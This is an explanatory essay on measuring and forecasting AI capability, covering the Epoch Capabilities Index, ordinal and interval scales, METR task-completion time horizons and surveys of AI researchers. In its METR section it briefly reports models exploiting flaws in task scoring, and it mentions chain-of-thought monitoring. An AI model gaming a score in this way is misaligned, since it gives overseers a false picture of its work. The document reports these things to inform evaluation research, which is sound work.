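An index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and they do. *General capability*, Gregory Lewis's 2026 essay on measuring AI, cites a test from the *Rosetta Stone* paper in which the equation accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores. That figure is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because some of the variation comes from certain benchmarks being harder for every model, and the equation captures that too.

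A common factor also doesn't have to be a general ability such as reasoning. Among schoolchildren of all ages, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size rise together, but only because the children are growing up. Model size could likewise make scores on different benchmarks rise together. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, that it often does.

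Kearns compares two ways of getting from scores to capabilities. Social scientists use latent factor models, which infer hidden abilities from the pattern of scores. This approach leaves out the AI model's size, so the main "ability" it finds is often just size. Computer scientists adapt scaling laws, which predict performance from size, but they ignore measurement error. If a benchmark has mislabelled answers or leaked questions, they count the resulting distortions in the scores as part of the model's capability.

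Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences a few capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with room for error at the second step. Kearns fitted all three approaches to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The combined model removed the dominant factor that seemed to stand for size, and it predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

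If a general factor mostly reflects model size, a forecaster who extends it is predicting that models will keep growing. It's hard to say how far this applies to the ECI, because the leading companies seldom publish the size of their models. Much of the progress since 2024 also seems to have come from new training methods and longer chains of thought, which parameter counts don't measure.

The ECI has no separate score for reasoning, but Epoch AI publishes scores for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general one. A model with 160 for maths and 155 overall does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with 160 overall. Someone forecasting mathematical research should probably start from the maths score. Epoch AI also warns that developers of downloadable models may train towards benchmarks more aggressively than others do, in which case those models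 are further behind than their scores suggest.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did give reasoning its own component, in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, they split this into ten parts and give each a weight of 10%:

- general knowledge
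- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems that require more than stored knowledge, for example by deduction, spotting a pattern or planning. GPT-4 got none of the 10 points for it and GPT-5 got 7. Their total AGI scores were 27% and 57%. Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories.

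Epoch AI infers from the data how much each benchmark should count. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their weights, and a forecaster may reasonably choose others. A model that can't remember last week's experiments might be badly handicapped at AI research however well it reasons, and a total score can hide that. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory, a deficit they compare to amnesia.

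A score of 57% also doesn't necessarily mean that AI is more than halfway to AGI. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029, but only if the last 43 points are no harder to gain, point for point, than those 30.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Lewis rejects that kind of assumption for every current measure of AI capability. His argument uses a standard distinction between three types of scale:

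- An **ordinal** scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much.
- An **interval** scale also has units of equal size. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30.
- A **ratio** scale has equal units and a true zero, so multiplication makes sense. Forty seconds is twice as long as twenty, but 40 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 20.

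Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30 on some index, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, and the yearly gain now grows from 300 to 500. With square roots, the scores are about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and the second gain is smaller than the first. All three versions put the models in the same order. If the data establish only that order, we can't tell from them whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

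Lewis therefore says that claims that progress is speeding up need an interval scale, and claims that one model is twice as capable as another need a ratio scale. Strictly, saying that progress was faster this year than last requires only a way to tell which of two gains is larger. Lewis allows that people can sometimes do this without measuring. Most would agree that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than it is from Iceland, even though they have no unit of democracy. But people's impressions of successive AI models differ too much to be of much help.

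A raw benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of questions answered correctly, but not for the ability needed to answer them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a benchmark may contain many tasks of similar difficulty, so a ten-point gain early on can reflect a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain later. The essay is less critical of measures that directly estimate some real-world quantity.

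The case for equal units is stronger for chess ratings, because a fixed difference in rating always means the same odds of winning. But the best chess programs never lose to people, which by this measure would make them infinitely better at chess, and few would say they are. Lewis thinks a large part of their advantage is that they don't make clear mistakes. Outside games, it is even less obvious that ability is the same thing as the odds of beating someone.

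The ECI is more sophisticated than a raw score, but Lewis argues that its equal units come from the logistic curve and not from the models. When the slope is 1, the curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit, the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve would size these gains differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem in itself, since other plausible curves fit about as well and give broadly similar results.

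Lewis's more serious objection is that the calculation assumes every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. It isn't clear why chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks should all do so. Without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. In November 2026, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to its *Our latest work*. But the method keeps the logistic curve for every benchmark, so the objection still applies.

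Even a perfect version of the index would measure only how readily models answer benchmark questions. Lewis thinks this ability would rank models in roughly the same order as their real capability, but the relationship between the two could otherwise take almost any form.

In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI defends the index's scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It treats a change in the trend's slope as a real change in the speed of progress. It also says that individual values mean nothing on their own, and that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

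People's impressions of the models don't clearly support the claim about equal units. The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimated that capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the later jump impressed many people less. The paper suggests that the many releases in between made the later jump less noticeable, or that the data on older models were too thin. Lewis's explanation is that the units were never equal.

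### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The dispute over units matters most for the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024, which many forecasts now build on. An early analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024. Epoch AI estimated in its newsletter that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim more thoroughly. It fitted eight curves to the earlier data from each of four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. The measures were the ECI, an index of maths benchmarks, an index built from WeirdML, and the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

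On three of the four measures, two straight lines fit best, one for models without reasoning training and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

Lewis suggests that the tests may have changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Suppose models steadily gain 10 points a year in maths and 2 in writing. An index that weights the two equally rises by 6 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of maths to 90%, the index rises by 9.2 points a year, so progress seems to have sped up by about half even though neither rate has changed. Epoch AI fits all its data at once instead of reweighting each year, so the real effect would be less direct.

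Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. That fits the idea that the index has tilted towards the strengths of newer models, but Lewis acknowledges two explanations that involve no such tilt. The new benchmarks may separate models more sharply, which the equation already corrects for. Or older benchmarks may look shallow because most of the models tested are recent ones that score near the maximum on them. Lewis calls this analysis "far from conclusive".

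METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time as the ECI, but Lewis doubts that this is independent evidence of acceleration. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions and most of the rest are longer projects. The speed-up appears roughly where models finish with the short tasks and start on the longer ones. Because errors compound over many steps, a small gain in reliability raises the success rate more on long tasks than on short ones, so steady improvement could look faster once the longer tasks begin to affect the results.

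Lewis also points out that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon falls by about a quarter if someone edits the data so that the model succeeds at all the short tasks it failed. A model shouldn't look worse for making fewer mistakes, so this suggests that one curve doesn't fit both short and long tasks well.

Both sides can explain the lack of acceleration on WeirdML. Lewis expects none on a single benchmark whose mix of tasks hasn't shifted. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for, and that there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Recalculating the ECI using, for each model, only benchmarks published before that model could help test Lewis's explanation. If the acceleration disappeared, that explanation would look much stronger, though the older benchmarks may be too close to saturation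 to give a clear answer.

Epoch AI and Lewis disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Epoch AI says that its three accelerating measures mostly cover maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Progress in maths and programming probably sped up, since the change appears in several measures and Lewis has shown only that part of it could be an artefact. But a figure such as "two to three times as fast" is much less certain, and it would be a mistake to apply it to reasoning in general.

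### Exponential time horizons as straight lines

The ECI has risen along fairly straight lines, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. Lewis argues that the two graphs are nearly the same except for the vertical axis, even though they suggest very different futures.

METR's calculation is also close to an item response model. It predicts a model's chance of completing a task from the difference between two logarithms:

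P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon and α is again a slope. Log h takes the place of capability in the ECI equation, and log t takes the place of difficulty. Each doubling of the horizon raises log h by a fixed amount, which Lewis finds corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's set of tasks. If a model's score rises by six percentage points every few months, its time horizon will therefore grow exponentially.

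Lewis's explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with the difficulty of a task. An educated adult answers a multiplication question faster than a child, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one question from a PhD student's maths exam. Few people would conclude that the student is thousands of times better at maths than the adult.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability rises in proportion to minutes, this 426-minute increase was larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. If capability rises with the logarithm of minutes, the upgrade added about 1.3 doublings, compared with the 8.2 doublings from one minute to 293. The second description is much more believable. It also agrees with the ECI, on which Opus 4.6 is five points ahead of Opus 4.5. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly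 one doubling of the time horizon.

However, redrawing the graph doesn't delay any forecast stated in hours. If horizons double every six months, they grow from one hour to 64 hours in three years on either axis. Hours can also be the right unit for estimating how much work a model can do unsupervised. Lewis grants that it is a fair first guess that a model able to do tasks twice as long is twice as productive, though he finds that actual productivity gains have followed time horizons only loosely. His argument does undermine the inference from "time horizons are growing exponentially" to "AI capability is growing exponentially".

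### Forecasts that need only a ranking

If Lewis is right, forecasters can still trust an index's ranking of models, at least roughly, and that ranking is enough for many useful forecasts.

| Forecast | What it requires | Safe with only a ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model will outrank today's best model within a year | Order | Yes |
| Chinese models will trail American ones by less than six months | Order and release dates | Yes |
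| A model will score 90% on a named benchmark by a set date | The raw score | Yes |
| Progress will be faster next year than this year | Comparable gains | No |
| Models will be twice as capable in two years | Equal units and a true zero | No |

The length of a lag is particularly useful because it is measured in months, which are equal units. In Epoch AI's September data, the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked between two OpenAI models from February and March. It was therefore four to five months behind, regardless of how much capability an ECI point represents.

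Forecasters can also use an index score as a label for a known model's level. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Claude Fable by March 2027, and defined that level as an ECI of 160 or higher. The forecast doesn't depend on the index having equal units, because 160 only marks a place in the ranking, just below Claude Fable 5.

Extending a trend line is riskier because a forecaster has to choose the scale on which to assume the trend is straight, and a line that is straight on one scale curves on another. Stretching the scale after drawing the line doesn't change the date when it crosses a given level, but extending a straight line on the new scale can give a different date. Epoch AI's tests on later data give some reason to trust its straight lines for about six months, but very little reason to trust them for ten years. The tests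 also provide very little basis for saying what ECI score a model would need to take over AI research.

Rankings are uncertain when models are close. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, but slightly behind it in the September 2026 data. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results come in, so a model's rank can change without anyone testing it again. A forecast that depends on an index should specify which version of the index will settle it, and how to settle it if two models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

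## Task time horizons

METR's time horizons express a model's ability in hours of skilled human work, so forecasters can compare them with a job. Most people have some idea of what a researcher gets done in a month, but nobody knows what index score a model would need to take over AI research. The AI Futures Project has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this claim and disputes it.

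Time horizons suit a definition of reasoning based on outcomes, because a model that finishes a long task has completed many connected steps, by whatever means. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, observed that AI agents often seem to have the skill for each step but struggle to string the steps together. Hours of human work still measure reasoning only indirectly, since a task can take a person all day because it needs either careful thought or a lot of typing.

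### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first chooses tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks: 66 very short software actions, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and the five research problems of RE-Bench. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has a clear goal that a program can check.

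A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs would understand.

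METR then pays skilled people, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no successful times, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

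To test a model, METR connects it to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Staff adjust this setup using a small, separate set of tasks, then run the model on each of the main tasks, usually six to eight times. They look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those scores by hand. The process takes at least a week or two.

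The last step is to fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. This is the S-shaped curve described in the previous section, with h for the model's 50% horizon and α for the slope. To keep a large family of similar tasks from dominating the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so 16 similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones. The horizon at any success rate p can then be read off the curve:

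horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/α)

At a success rate of 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4. If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, using natural logarithms, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth as long. The model would have about a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, which is twice as long as its 50% horizon. With a steeper slope of 0.86, its 80% horizon would be about 2.4 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

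A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the model works alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gave GPT-5 two-hour jobs would therefore have found it almost perfectly reliable for some kinds of job and useless for others.

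### From one hour to twelve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models going back to 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour, compared with about five minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted these results much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date.

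By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) therefore added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Horizons rose for most recent models, including by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4.

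With the early points lower and the late ones higher, the trend became steeper:

| Trend starting in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models had not changed, and the new testing software made little difference, so most of the change came from the tasks and from chance variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The figure for the trend since 2019 barely changed because METR reused its old results for the oldest models.

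The trend's starting year changed the forecast even more than the tasks did. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. From there, time horizons would reach a working month (167 hours) in about 32 months on the trend since 2019, but in less than 15 months on the trend since 2024.

Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate how much longer a task would have to be for the model to fail. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

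### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of tasks, many of which it expects to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

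The rise from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than one every 3.6 months, but the 4.2-month figure mixes two sets of tasks and uses only the first and last points. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and describes 27 hours as about a working week, though it is closer to three and a half working days.

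Other evidence from the autumn shows rapid gains on verifiable tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks. It based this mainly on a task modelled on a well-known contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

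The update also included tasks that call for judgement and give no quick feedback. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

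Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Its staff still found none of the designs useful, so a design can evidently clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use.

Designing evaluations is a good test for a forecast about AI research, because AI researchers do it as part of their job and the people scoring the designs know what they need. But there are few judgement tasks, and the scorers all work for one organisation and may share particular tastes. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to stay hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on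 them.

The gap probably exists because models improve most where a computer can grade their work during training. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and even then people may disagree about it. Rafael Harth classed this kind of work as Type B, reasoning whose result nobody can easily verify. METR's results are some of the first direct evidence of how far models lag on it.

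### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster who trusts the trend can turn it into a date by counting doublings. If a horizon is H hours now and doubles every d months, it reaches T hours after:

months = d × log₂(T / H)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.63 doublings from 27 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon 9.5 months after the November update, in early September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours, so models would reach it after 22 months, around the end of September 2028.

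These dates are for a 50% success rate. A company that wants a model to succeed four times out of five has to use the 80% horizon. If we assume that is a fifth of the 50% horizon, reaching the same task length takes another 2.3 doublings, which add 8 months. That ratio is too high for some models. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon, which would make the delay 12 months.

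All of this assumes that the work has checkable answers. METR has not published a comparable horizon for hard-to-check work, so a forecaster has to guess one. If models can now do hard-to-check reasoning that takes a person one hour, and this horizon doubles every seven months, as in METR's original trend, it would reach a working month after 7.4 doublings, or 52 months, in March 2031.

| Assumptions | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
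|---|---|---|
| Checkable work, 50% success: 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 | 22 |
| The same at 80% success, if that horizon is a fifth as long | 18 | 31 |
| The same at 80% success, if that horizon is a tenth as long | 21 | 34 |
| Hard-to-check work, 50% success: one hour now, doubling every 7 months | 52 | 77 |

The forecast date for a time horizon of one working month depends far more on the type of task than on the required success rate. Requiring 80% success delays the date by 8 to 12 months, while switching to hard-to-check work delays it by 42. About 17 of those 42 months come from starting at a horizon of one hour instead of 27, and the other 25 from slower doubling. Two forecasters could accept every number METR has published and still disagree by three and a half years over whether research mostly requires solving checkable problems or mostly requires judgement.

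No measurement supports the one-hour starting horizon or the seven-month doubling time, so the 52 months should not be treated as a prediction. A forecaster impressed by the progress on evaluation design might start hard-to-check work at eight hours and give it the same 3.6-month doubling time as checkable work, which would put a horizon of one working month only 16 months away. Better measurements of hard-to-check work would therefore improve forecasts of AI research more than measuring the 27 hours more precisely would.

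It is also unclear whether a 2,000-hour task is a sensible target. Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence and works at METR, points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Splitting up the work of fixing one failing test wouldn't help, but a month-long software project may go faster if several people take separate parts, and a year-long one should nearly always be divided. Very few year-long projects are a single task in the way that fixing a bug is, though a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture may be.

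Cotra suggests that if long projects are collections of shorter tasks, models that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some models managing others. The 50% horizon reaches 80 hours in under six months on the November trend, but doing such tasks consistently requires a higher success rate, which would come later. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a big but easily divided project wouldn't count as very hard.

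### How certain the levels and the trend are

A forecast can depend heavily on its starting level. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12, or 3.6 doublings. At the November doubling time, a forecaster who started from the bottom would expect each subsequent milestone about 13 months later than one who started from the top.

METR's (2026) analysis of its own modelling choices found that the selection of tasks was the most important source of this uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so a few tasks can change a result substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Almost all of the drop came from the few RE-Bench problems, which test optimisation, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially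 good at that. This makes leaked answers a less likely explanation, as does Anthropic's statement that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve, since one curve does not fit both short and long tasks well. Occasional failures on very short tasks make the whole curve shallower, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. When METR tried a range of other reasonable curves, the 50% horizon for recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. A forecaster whose prediction depends on reliable models might therefore need to add less delay than the published 80% figures imply.

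The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably a little shorter than recorded, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to top the list. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR warns against relying on those numbers. The new tasks' human times are also uncertain, since Faisal reports that most of them are estimates.

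*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on LessWrong at the end of November, examined how errors in the human times affect the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If all the human times were wrong by as much as skilled people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

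The two results are consistent because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which raises the trend line on a logarithmic graph without making it steeper. In the forecast of when models will reach a horizon of one working month, a 10% error in the doubling time changes the date by about a month, and a 2.3-fold difference in the level of the trend changes it by about four months. Both effects are small compared with that of the type of task, which changes the date by 42 months.

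ErnestScribbler also considered the people who attempted a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it calculates a task's length. Accounting for them makes the tasks look longer and raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for noise lowers horizons, so applying either correction alone and calling the result the true horizon would be a mistake.

The published doubling time would be too long if more skilled people tended to attempt the harder tasks. Their times would make those tasks look too short, and the latest models, whose horizons depend most on the hard tasks, would be better than they appear. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

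The robust trend also depends on treating human time as a measure of difficulty for AI, which works better at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose nearly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

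The easy stretch of task lengths probably exaggerates how fast models improved between 2023 and early 2025. METR's revised estimates put the March 2023 GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, so the trend over that period crosses the whole stretch. It doesn't explain the rapid growth since then, when horizons were already above 30 minutes. A similar flat or steep stretch could exist among tasks that take weeks, but there are too few such tasks to find out, and any forecast of when horizons will reach a working month has to extrapolate across that range.

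### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Critics object more to what METR measures than to its statistics. In *Against the METR graph*, Transformer criticizes the tasks as unrealistic and cites the original paper's finding that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of them. Messy tasks are closer to ordinary work, with unclear goals or conditions that change during the task. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, also notes that METR's tasks are well defined and easy to verify. The 30% figure is from early 2025 and is a poor guide to how current models perform, but models may well still do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones.

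METR accepts much of this. It says that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks and usually involve other people and goals that no program can score. It confirms that agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study. In later work, it found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Code may pass every test and still be too badly organised or documented for a colleague to accept.

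METR argues that the clean tasks make the comparison fair. Someone who has worked on a project for years knows things that neither a hired contractor nor an AI agent does, so METR gives both the same limited information. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. It also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work, let alone automate every job.

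This is a fair answer to the charge that METR's results are wrong, but forecasters still have to convert newcomers' task times into experienced employees' times. Suppose an experienced employee needs one hour for a task that takes a newcomer five. A model with a five-hour horizon can then replace only one hour of the employee's work, and replacing five hours would take 2.3 more doublings, or about 8 months. The factor of five is invented, and it would be smaller if the employer gave the model the project's history to read. If the factor stays constant, it only delays the predicted date. The larger worry is that the gap between clean and messy work could grow, which would make the trend on clean tasks steadily less informative. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from company data that the gap is already growing.

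Another criticism is that companies could train towards the test. The post *How to game the METR plot* notes that only about 14 of the original tasks were between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours long, a range that mattered greatly for the models of 2025. The HCAST paper briefly describes every task, and most of those in this range involve cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering. A company could therefore train towards these tasks without seeing them.

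For most models, leaving out METR's public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, which is good evidence against memorised solutions. But a company that trained on similar problems would also do better on the private tasks, so the comparison can't rule out such training. Whether this training counts as cheating depends on the forecast. If training a model on machine-learning engineering makes it better at that work, that is real progress towards automated AI research, but much weaker evidence that the model now reasons better in general or would do well in law or medicine.

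### Other kinds of work and reasoning without written steps

METR has also estimated horizons for tasks outside its usual three fields. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference takes about 12 months to close at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 23 months at a doubling time of seven. A forecaster who applies the 27-hour horizon to another occupation could be wrong by years, even if horizons there grow just as steadily. It would be safer to start from a measurement in that occupation, even a rough one, and borrow only the trend.

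Horizons also depend on whether a model can write down its steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models do on 43 benchmarks when they have to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 had about a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. This horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, it would take more than four years to reach an hour.

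The gap between this result and METR's is very large, but we can't attribute all of it to the missing steps, because the tasks differ too much and METR's software agents can also run code, see what went wrong and try again. Like the results of tests without tools, the three-minute figure is a poor basis for most forecasts of AI power. It is more useful for judging how much a model could work out without leaving a written record, which matters for supervising AI systems by reading their chains of thought.

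## Expert judgement as a measure

When no program can score a piece of work, researchers usually ask experts in the field to grade it. They also ask experts to forecast what AI systems will be able to do in ten or thirty years. Grading and forecasting are different skills. A biologist may see within minutes that a model has designed a bad experiment and still have no idea when a model will design a good one. Both grades and forecasts can change a great deal with the wording of the question.

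### Every task or every occupation

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

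The team used two descriptions of machines that outperform people at everything. In the first, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in the second, the same is true of every occupation. For both, the team told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116.

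An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The predicted date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. The 2016 survey had a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that its 352 respondents put the automation of every task about 45 years away and the automation of all labour 122 years away.

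Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have assumed that employers had to adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

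The form of the answer also made a difference. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the rest gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group put even odds on AI being able to do every task within 34 years, and the second group within 17. The familiar date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2057 and 2040, and the team doesn't know which form of question is more accurate.

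Some evidence favours the earlier dates. In the published version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human level since they joined it. Extending that progress at a steady rate gave a median of 19 more years to reach human level. This is much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation, though it concerns single research areas and ignores any acceleration.

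Who responds can also skew a survey's results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Only 15% of those invited to the 2023 survey took part. But Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond and expected human-level machines sooner. Correcting for that difference would make the forecast dates earlier.

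All of these answers predate reasoning models, so they are now better evidence about how wording affects answers than about AI. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but as of May 2026 it had not posted the results on its blog.

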